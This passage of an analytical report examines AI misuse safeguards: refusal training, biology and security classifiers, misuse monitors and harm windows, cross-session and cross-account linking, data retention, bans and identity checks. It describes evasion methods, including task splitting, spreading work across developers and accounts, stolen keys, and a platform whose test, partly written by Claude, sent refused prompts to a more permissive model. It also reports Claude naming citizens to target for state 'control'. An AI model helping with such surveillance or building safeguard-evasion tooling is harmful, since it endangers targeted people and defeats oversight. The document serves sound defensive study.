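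GTG-14021, a set of three linked operations by people connected to Chinese police and state security bodies, shows a different kind of failure. In one operation, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". In another, Claude complied over many sessions. The actors had not hidden what they were doing, and one of their manuals included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The limit on *H* does not explain this result, because the model had the information it needed to refuse.

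A refusal blocks only one attempt, and the user can ask again. If a model refused each attempt with a probability of 90%, and the attempts were independent, it would refuse all of ten attempts only about 35% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a user can learn from a refusal and a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better on this test than earlier models. In tests of long conversations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted.

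### What the published scores measure

Safeguards look much better in developers' test scores than in these cases. The table below shows two of the scores Anthropic published in September 2026, both from tests of single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model did not help with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that it refused. Anthropic ran the tests without its classifiers. It tested the model both on its own, through the API (the interface that software uses), and in its chat app, Claude.ai, which adds standing instructions to each conversation.

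| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The app's instructions made every model give harmful help less often and refuse unnecessarily slightly more often. The grading was strict, and many of Fable 5.1's failures were responses that refused the explicit request and discouraged the activity but then gave related practical detail.

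Most requests in these tests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the text alone is usually enough to tell them apart, and *d*, as defined above, is close to 1. The scores therefore measure how well a model applies its policy when the purpose is plain, and they are weak evidence of how it handles users who withhold their purpose.

OpenAI has a harder test, which covers conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically no single message reveals a harmful intention, but the conversation as a whole can, so the text still contains clues for the model to find. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on this test. It also says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

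Classifiers, too, do well against known attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a retrained classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking did similarly well in outside tests. According to Anthropic, the company 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

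The most direct evidence on withheld purposes comes from a third company, Trajectory Labs. Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented weaknesses. They never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, however, they got related material through requests that Anthropic's policy allows, because each request was defensive or educational on its own. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would mean it gave the testers little uplift, but Anthropic reports no comparison.

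A model can also assess a conversation after it has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 did this with a 1% false positive rate. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the stronger classifier is also a model judging the same conversation, so the 78% would not reflect cases where a user hid the purpose so well that both models missed it.

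### Biology requests that serve two purposes

A classifier can limit harm without knowing the user's purpose if it blocks a subject for everyone. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country it does not serve had spent several weeks using Claude to study how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Such research could help scientists recognise a pandemic strain early or help someone create one. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. Its classifiers block such high-risk work on stronger models, so all of the exchanges, which ran to thousands of messages, were with two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited.

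The classifiers in this case reduced Claude's help to what a weak model could give, but they did not stop the project. Anthropic estimated this reduction itself, and it could not tell from its logs whether the researcher took harder questions to another company. Some researchers do have that option, because Anthropic found a separate platform for life scientists that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

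Two other projects met little resistance. One researcher used Claude to catalogue components of animal venoms and design new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered targets linked to paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That instruction might be a warning sign, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work. Anthropic banned both accounts because the users were in countries it does not serve.

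Anthropic says the classifier let this work through by design. It was meant to stop novices from getting information that would give them access to known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these projects concerned new compounds. A grant application on poxviruses also passed, partly because it explicitly aimed to weaken the virus. Anthropic notes that the same findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance what makes the virus dangerous.

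Anthropic concludes from these cases that no one can reliably identify the user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". This holds for any single request that both legitimate and malicious users would send, because the classifier has to either allow it or block it. But many biology requests are useful to patients and students and of little use to someone developing a weapon, so the conclusion doesn't hold for biology as a whole.

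Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. By August, biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but users should see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. The original classifier had been blocking many requests that a more precise one could safely allow. The new one still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, among other topics, and the dual-use argument is strongest there.

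### The cost of blocking whole fields

When requests remain ambiguous, a developer can block every request in the field. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument, because it prevents harm by giving up the benefit. Reports differ on how much this blocks. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and computer security questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and it flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

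These figures are compatible. If 4% of all sessions concern a blocked field and the classifier blocks every one, the average user loses very little while a biologist loses access to the model for their work. The biologist still gets an answer from a weaker fallback model, but Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of what such research can produce. Scientists developed captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and a similar project today would probably trigger the classifier.

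In computer security, Anthropic has replaced part of a broad block with a narrower rule. The rule lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users usually receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest safeguards block 60% fewer harmless uses, partly because of this change.

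The rule uses something in the request as a rough sign of who is asking. This sign will sometimes be wrong, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and some defenders have only the compiled program. OpenAI warned of similar errors before Astra's release, saying the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

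Anthropic now considers trusted access the only safe option for frontier biology. Trusted access gives verified users capabilities withheld from the public, and verification gives the developer evidence about the user that the request does not contain. Neither trusted access nor a block on the whole field would suit the sign-in pages of GTG-30006 or the supplier searches of GTG-27006, because too much ordinary use involves web development and purchasing for a developer to block them or restrict them to verified users.

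## Monitors that follow a task across messages and sessions

Refusal training and classifiers have to handle each request as it arrives, but a monitor can review requests later and together, such as GTG-27006's supplier searches and the briefings that revealed their purpose. This requires the developer to keep some record of what its customers ask.

### What a monitor reads and what it scores

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view, cadence and score. The view is the part of the record that the monitor reads, from just the latest message to the whole conversation. The cadence is how often it gives a verdict, for instance after every message or only after the agent's messages. The score is a number for how suspicious the material looks, from 1 to 10 in most of the paper's tests. The developer chooses the score at which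 the monitor raises a flag.

Monitors that see the same material can still score different things. A content-framed monitor rates what the conversation is about, including the user's requests and any documents in it. An action-framed monitor rates what the agent does or says it will do. The difference matters because some of the text in an agent's log comes from neither the user nor the agent. For example, an agent that sorts someone's inbox may read a stranger's email telling it to forward the owner's bank statements. Researchers call this prompt injection. Here the user is the victim, whereas in task splitting the user hides the purpose.

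Monitors that read more of a conversation's history cost more to run. Suppose a conversation has 100 messages of 200 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once processes 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole history after every message processes about a million. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the number of tokens the second monitor processes. A developer can save money by having the monitor give a verdict less often, but the agent can then do more between checks.

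### The harm window

A monitor needs to flag a harmful task early enough to prevent the harm, since a developer can't recall data that an agent has already sent to a thief, but a monitor that stopped agents at the first odd request would interrupt a lot of honest work. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In their main test of timing, a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

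In one of their transcripts, which has 72 messages numbered from 0, a user leads an agent through a scheme to steal employees' passwords. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent commits to passing on the stolen data at message 67, and the window closes when it does so at message 68. A flag at message 14 therefore counts as early and a flag at message 71 as late. A stricter judge might open the window at message 14 because the draft is already deceptive, and such choices affect how well a monitor appears to do.

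### Seventeen monitors on the same transcripts

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user splits a task into parts, with or without unrelated requests in between. Others contain injected instructions. The rest are harmless counterparts and cases where the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on the transcripts.

They report each monitor's AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well it separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful transcripts score 9 and 6, and two harmless ones score 7 and 3. The harmful transcript scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing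 gives 0.5.

AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful transcripts flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold changes. A developer must choose one threshold, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at the false positive rate the developer can accept.

The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google. The last column gives the share of harmful split tasks in which the first flag fell inside the harm window, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

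| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC, split tasks | AUC, injected instructions | First flag in window, split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% |
| The whole history | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% |
| The whole history | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% |
| Passages that a model quotes from the history | The quoted passages | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% |

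The content-framed monitor did no better than guessing on injected instructions, as one would expect from the benchmark's design. The agent reads the same malicious instruction in the harmless and harmful transcripts, but ignores it in the harmless ones. Only the agent's behaviour differs, and the monitor was not rating that. Even at its strictest usable threshold, the monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts.

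On split tasks, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful transcripts, but none placed its first flag inside the window more than half the time. Almost all the misplaced flags came too early. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, many were reactions to real preparation, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the share of first flags that fell inside it by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they tried.

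A test with refusals gives a better reason to worry about early flags. Pramod and colleagues took harmful transcripts, cut them off partway and had the agent refuse at that point. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, action-framed monitors running on most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. The agent had done nothing harmful in these transcripts, so blocking it at that point achieves nothing. The same flag could still help a developer find a hybrid actor, because a refused request is evidence about the person who made it.

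A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and other models labelled where the harm began in the split tasks. Two models labelled the same 40 transcripts and chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The thresholds also favoured the monitors. When Pramod and colleagues set them in advance on separate data, the share of well-timed flags on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

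### Why most alerts are false

Harmful transcripts make up a large share of a benchmark but a very small share of real traffic. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and it detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The developer would get 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real. At the 10% false positive rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, the developer would get about a million false alerts.

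Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can therefore be high in a test and very low in use. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a monitor that evaluates each session separately. On a balanced set of attacks and ordinary conversations, its precision was 96.2% and it caught 44.6% of the attacks. If half of the cases were attacks, its false positive rate was about 1.8%. If attacks were as rare as in the example above, only about one flag in 4,000 would be correct.

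Further checks can reduce the number of alerts that people have to read. Suppose a slower and more careful model reviews the 100,000 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and discards 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts among about 1,000 false ones, which a team of people could read. This assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag anyone who discusses computer viruses, the second will pass on many of the false alerts it was meant to remove.

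### Adding up weak evidence

Linking a person's sessions can reveal what rereading only one of them would miss, and even weak signs become informative if there are enough of them.

Suppose the odds that a given user is working on a harmful project are 1 to 100,000. The monitor looks for a sign that is three times as common in the sessions of harmful users as in those of harmless ones, such as an unusual interest in staying anonymous. Each session with the sign multiplies the odds by 3, provided that the sessions are independent evidence. After *n* such sessions,

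odds = (1 / 100,000) × 3ⁿ.

After two sessions, the odds that the user means harm are 9 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.009%. After ten, they are 59,049 to 100,000, or about 37%. An eleventh session would make harmful intent more likely than not. Ten such sessions are clearly worth investigating together, though none is on its own. They don't justify a ban, since almost two thirds of users with such a record would be harmless.

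The weak point of this method is its assumption that each session is independent evidence. Someone whose job is to test the security of clients' networks might show the same sign in every session for one innocent reason. Ten of those sessions are hardly better evidence than one, and a monitor that multiplied the odds by 3 each time would wrongly arrive at a probability of 37%. The developer also has to know that the ten sessions belong to the same person, which depends on its account checks.

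### Memory for each user

Real monitors keep some record of a user's past requests and have a model judge it. They rarely multiply odds explicitly. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, since revised), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared ways of keeping and judging such records. They found that splitting up a task can get a well-guarded model to help with work it would refuse if asked outright, and that the pieces are harder to detect one by one than jailbreaks.

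The memory tests simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. A simple defence reads only the most recent requests. It worked when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful, but failed when many harmless requests came between the harmful ones and pushed the older evidence out. The proposed alternative keeps up to 30 of the requests that a classifier rated most harmful, however old they are. A model then reads these together and judges the user.

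Memory helped the larger model more. It raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama Guard 3 8B, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on examples of the attacks, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. This makes sense, because the monitor has to work out what the saved requests add up to. Both models are now old, so a current one might benefit more from the same record. False positives still rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of what a user sent.

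*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that monitoring the full history did not give the best results. The study compared a model that judged each session alone, a model that read the complete log of all sessions, and a model that read only the 50 fragments ranked as most important. It tested them on attacks spread over several sessions, then on harder versions with milder wording, including cases that cannot be detected from any single session.

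On the harder set, recall (the share of attacks caught) fell by about half for both the single-session judge and the full-log reader. The full log fitted easily within the model's text limit, so the full-log reader had the evidence but failed to connect it. The reader with the short list did best on both sets. Each set had only 54 scenarios, and all the monitors ran on Claude models, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact size of the drop.

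Isak and Dressman go further and ignore the user's requests. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads only the AI's answers and permanently records which components the user has obtained. The monitor flags the user once they have enough components for one attack. It doesn't consider the user's stated reasons, which is an advantage when those reasons may be lies.

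This approach caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for the monitor that judged sessions separately. Its precision, inferred from the reported scores, was about 95%. Using a short list of the most suspicious messages, similar to the one Azarafrooz tested, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions rather than from the exact form of the memory.

If ticks are permanent, an honest and busy user could collect many of the components on an expert's list over several years, a problem that a short test is unlikely to reveal. For example, a web designer may build a sign-in page for one client in March and write a password-reset email for another in June. A developer could let old ticks expire, but that would also benefit someone working slowly on a harmful project. The list also covers only attacks that the experts thought of in advance. Isak and Dressman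 tested just two kinds, phishing and homemade incendiary devices.

### Linking work across accounts

All of these defences assume that a user keeps one account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and link pieces of work by their content, so their monitor doesn't have to know who owns the accounts. It turns each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar numbers, and clusters similar transcripts. When a cluster contains enough mildly suspicious transcripts, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form one attack.

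The researchers hid cyberattacks carried out by groups of agents in simulated traffic. They measured the number of attacks a monitor caught and the share of harmless conversations in which it wrongly refused something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
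| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. However, both monitors caught fewer attacks at these settings when there was more harmless traffic to search, and real traffic may contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that their method "helps to catch but does not solve" this kind of misuse.

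For two months, six testers who could see the monitor's inner workings tried to defeat it. They exposed weaknesses that the researchers then reduced, including clusters that kept ambiguous material for too long and caused false alarms. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught people trying out jailbreaks, because they reused variants of the same attempt across sessions and user names. It flagged them more often as related material accumulated in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

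### Work that never reaches the developer

A monitor can cover only what the developer controls. Pramod and colleagues consider a project in which one agent directs several others. If a single company runs all the agents, its monitor can read everything, and the directing agent's log is the best one to check because it contains every instruction. If the directing agent runs elsewhere, the company sees only separate pieces of the project.

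In many hybrid actors, a person directs the work, so no log contains the whole plan unless that person writes it down. A monitor at one company also misses the answers the person gets from other companies' models and anything the person does without a model, such as offline work, phone calls, purchases and meetings.

A user can undo most of the benefit of linked sessions by also using another developer's model. Suppose the user with ten suspicious sessions had five with one developer and five with another. Each developer would calculate odds of 243 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.24%, while all ten sessions together would give 37%. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported that a Russian influence operation divided its work this way, using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI could read the prompts but would have had to find the videos elsewhere.

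The person's own actions also affect the harm window. Pramod and colleagues define the window by what the agent does, which works well if the agent executes the goal. But if the agent only drafts a letter, and the person prints it and uses it to deceive a pensioner, the log never shows the goal being executed, so a monitor cannot detect the end of the window. If the letter looks ordinary, the window may never open. Action-framed monitoring therefore works better against people who delegate whole processes to agents than against those who only ask for advice or drafts.

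### The privacy cost of a longer memory

A monitor can link today's session to one from last month only if the developer kept some record of the earlier one. To detect abuse of its API, OpenAI keeps logs that can include prompts and answers, by default for up to 30 days. Some businesses, such as banks and hospitals, are reluctant or forbidden to leave certain information with a supplier. Approved customers can therefore get zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing a request.

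Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a stricter rule that has applied to its most capable models since 9 June 2026. The company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of most businesses that previously had zero retention. It argues that its systems can detect some attacks, such as espionage campaigns, only by comparing many requests. Staff cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that they cannot alter. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

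Businesses objected to the data retention requirement, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Yet 30 days is short for catching slow projects. If a person has one suspicious session a week, the log contains only four or five of them at any time. With the odds used above, that gives a probability of between 0.08% and 0.24%. Ten sessions would give 37%, but the log never contains all ten at once.

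A developer could keep its conclusions for longer than the conversations they came from. A running total of the odds takes up a few bytes, and so does a list of ticks like Isak and Dressman's. Keeping only these long term would expose much less of what people write, but a lasting record that marks someone as a suspect is sensitive too. Once the conversations are deleted, the developer can't check whether an old tick was a mistake, and the user can't point to the context that would explain it.

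*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) concerns chatbots that may harm their users psychologically. To protect privacy, it suggests that monitors score the AI's answers instead of the user's messages, and that developers encrypt the results and keep them no longer than necessary. Isak and Dressman's monitor shows that scoring answers is also feasible for detecting misuse. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also advises against using detections to judge individual users, but a misuse monitor can hardly follow that advice, since its purpose is to find the accounts responsible.

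OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced systems meant to link sessions without their staff reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related interactions. The customer either stores the data or holds the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that can keep the data in the customer's cloud storage. Its flags go directly to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

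In both systems, software still processes the text, so customers have to trust what that software does with it. The systems also differ in whom they are likely to catch. Sending flags to the customer works well if someone has stolen the company's credentials or an employee is misusing the account, because the company wants to know. If the company itself is the hybrid actor, the flag warns the people under suspicion. OpenAI's system also alerts the customer, but OpenAI receives its own limited signal and can act on it even if the customer does nothing. Its staff then have to judge an account without reading the text, even though most alerts about rare misuse are likely to be false.

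In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists appeals among the unsolved problems. A customer can contest a wrong flag by showing OpenAI the conversations behind it, but these may be the ones the customer chose zero retention to protect.

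## Usage policies, account bans and verified access

A monitor's flag protects people only if someone acts on it. The usage policy gives the developer grounds to act, since a customer who breaks it can lose their account. Refusals and classifiers are based on text, but a developer enforcing its policy can use anything it learns about the customer, such as where they are and whom they work for. It can therefore cut off the person in a hybrid actor even if no single request looked harmful.

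### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic describes much the same procedure in most of its misuse cases. After receiving a lead, investigators examine the account and any others that share its infrastructure or patterns of use. They work out who is probably behind the activity, and the company bans the accounts it can link to that actor. It then builds new detections from the actor's behaviour and sometimes shares its findings with other companies, victims or governments.

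An investigation in May 2026 started from a grant application that Anthropic's biology classifier had blocked. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus whose symptoms can last for months. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, investigators looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

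A ban can extend to accounts that were not misused. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was writing software for armed drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic closed those eight as well, which ended the unrelated work but kept the group from moving its drone work to them.

Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. It told government authorities about an Iranian account used to compile guides to targeting US naval forces. It also told authorities about the chikungunya case, but left the researchers' names out of its public description because they are working scientists and it does not claim they meant harm. People who lose an account know it and can object, but they may never learn that the company has also reported them to a government.

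### What the rules cover

Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, the design of weapons, and networks of fake accounts that pose as independent voices. A separate policy lists the countries where people may use Claude, and the list excludes China, Russia and Iran. The country rule is often easier to apply because a developer can establish a user's location without knowing the user's intent. Anthropic relied on this rule to ban the venom and toxin researchers, whose work arguably had a medical purpose.

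Some of OpenAI's most specific rules are in the terms for customers who want extra capabilities. OpenAI says users of its programme for security professionals may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, giving false information in the application is a material breach.

Anthropic looks for people who evade its controls and bans them, while OpenAI's biology terms require customers to help with detection by reporting any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

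Both approaches treat a step much the same whether a person or an agent carried it out. The biology terms require most customers to cover third parties' claims from "any use" of their credentials that breaks the terms. Read literally, this includes what an agent does overnight. Anthropic likewise banned the accounts of an espionage group whose agents collected material on a schedule while their owners were away. These rules determine who loses access and who pays OpenAI's costs, but not who is liable to the victims.

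Fraud, which Anthropic treats as one of seven areas of harm, is harder to judge from an account's contents. Whether a message is fraudulent can depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the recipient knows that a model wrote it.

### What a ban leaves behind

A banned person loses access to the model but keeps their skill, their saved files and any finished software that runs without it. A ban is therefore less effective against someone who used the model to build a tool than against someone who needs the model every day.

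In Mali, a single Claude subscriber used the model to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, identifies people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption. Another component produces an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request, this component works without a warrant.

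Claude designed and wrote software for the platform but did not analyse the dossiers. The finished system uses language models that run on local computers, so it doesn't need a connection to Anthropic. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's help with engineering, but the intelligence service kept the platform. The service may find it harder to repair or extend the system, although another coding model could help.

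A ban can do more when an operation depends on the model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese case in which intelligence work on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, where an AI assistant helped produce thousands of investigations a month. Losing the assistant would stop much of that work until the office found a replacement. The office would still have its report templates, so the replacement would need little preparation.

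A ban also prevents more if it comes early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that a vendor was using to build a commercial surveillance product, which was still in its pilot stage. Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the product's later stages against real people. However, a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had already built a toolkit for running simulations offline, without Claude, by the time of its ban.

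### How quickly banned users return

The chikungunya application led Anthropic's investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform hid where its traffic came from and reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which kept the conversations out of Anthropic's records.

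The developers were less careful about their own work. To help build the platform, they used Claude through resellers and fake accounts that did not have zero retention. In those sessions, they described the researchers as customers who were sensitive to having requests blocked. To satisfy them, the developers added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude's safeguards still limited Claude, but the researchers lost only the help it could have given beyond the competitor's.

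Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

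A simple model shows why a quick return matters so much. Let *D* be the average number of days an account works before the developer bans it, and *R* the number of days the user then needs to get a new one. The share of time the user has access is

*D* / (*D* + *R*).

If each account lasts 30 days before it is banned and takes three days to replace, the user has access 91% of the time. Doubling the replacement time reduces this only to 83%. If the developer instead bans each account after three days, the user has access half the time. Bans therefore do little against a determined user unless the developer detects accounts quickly or the user needs a long time to replace them.

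A user with spare accounts can reduce *R* almost to zero. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Repeated bans can still produce evidence. After the operator of the virologists' platform returned, Anthropic learned that the developers had written a test for new versions of the service. The test sent prompts that Claude normally rejects, and it failed if any reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude had written much of the code, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

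### When the account belongs to someone else

Stolen API keys make a thief's activity look like the owner's. Anthropic says they are also worth money and let the thief run work at the owner's expense. In one set of break-ins, criminals took an AI key from a victim's systems and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. Another actor automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it had them.

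When a thief uses a stolen key, the developer's records show an established customer behaving strangely. Banning that customer would punish the victim, and the thief could move to another stolen key. Cancelling the key and warning its owner is more useful, but the developer first has to notice the change in behaviour. Anthropic says such theft is difficult to detect unless it can monitor a customer's traffic.

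Resellers can put many people behind one account. One relay that Anthropic found had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated them as one person would combine evidence about all of them. It might flag a harmful project that did not exist, or miss a real one among the unrelated work.

A network can also spread one customer's work across many accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were evenly spread, each account sent about 56, or fewer than six a day. An account with so little traffic looks like it belongs to an ordinary light user. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

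The person in a hybrid actor may not know which model they are working with. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, so they didn't know that Anthropic's usage policy applied to their requests and could hardly follow it or fear a ban. One of them was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person, and Anthropic believes this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

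Some resellers deceive their customers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' real Claude credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Strangers may then use Claude through those customers' accounts, hiding their own identities.

### Identity checks

Identity checks are meant to make it harder to get a false or replacement account. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that some Claude users must submit a government photo ID and a live selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, student cards, digital IDs and temporary paper documents.

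Passing the check lets a user keep an account or use certain capabilities. Anthropic can require the check when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. In the model above, the check should increase *R*, because a banned user needs another person's identity as well as another email address to open another account.

How much it increases *R* is uncertain. Anthropic reports no figures on how many banned users the check has kept out, and its own cases include criminals who got past similar checks elsewhere. One actor's operation passed automated identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, then saved the verified accounts for later. The actor also lured people into completing a genuine check and took over the session they had just verified. Even when an identity check establishes that a real person took part in signing up, someone else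 may use the account afterwards.

When Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, some users worried about what would happen to their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic promised not to train models on it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds that Persona holds the images, encrypts them and must delete them within set limits. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them.

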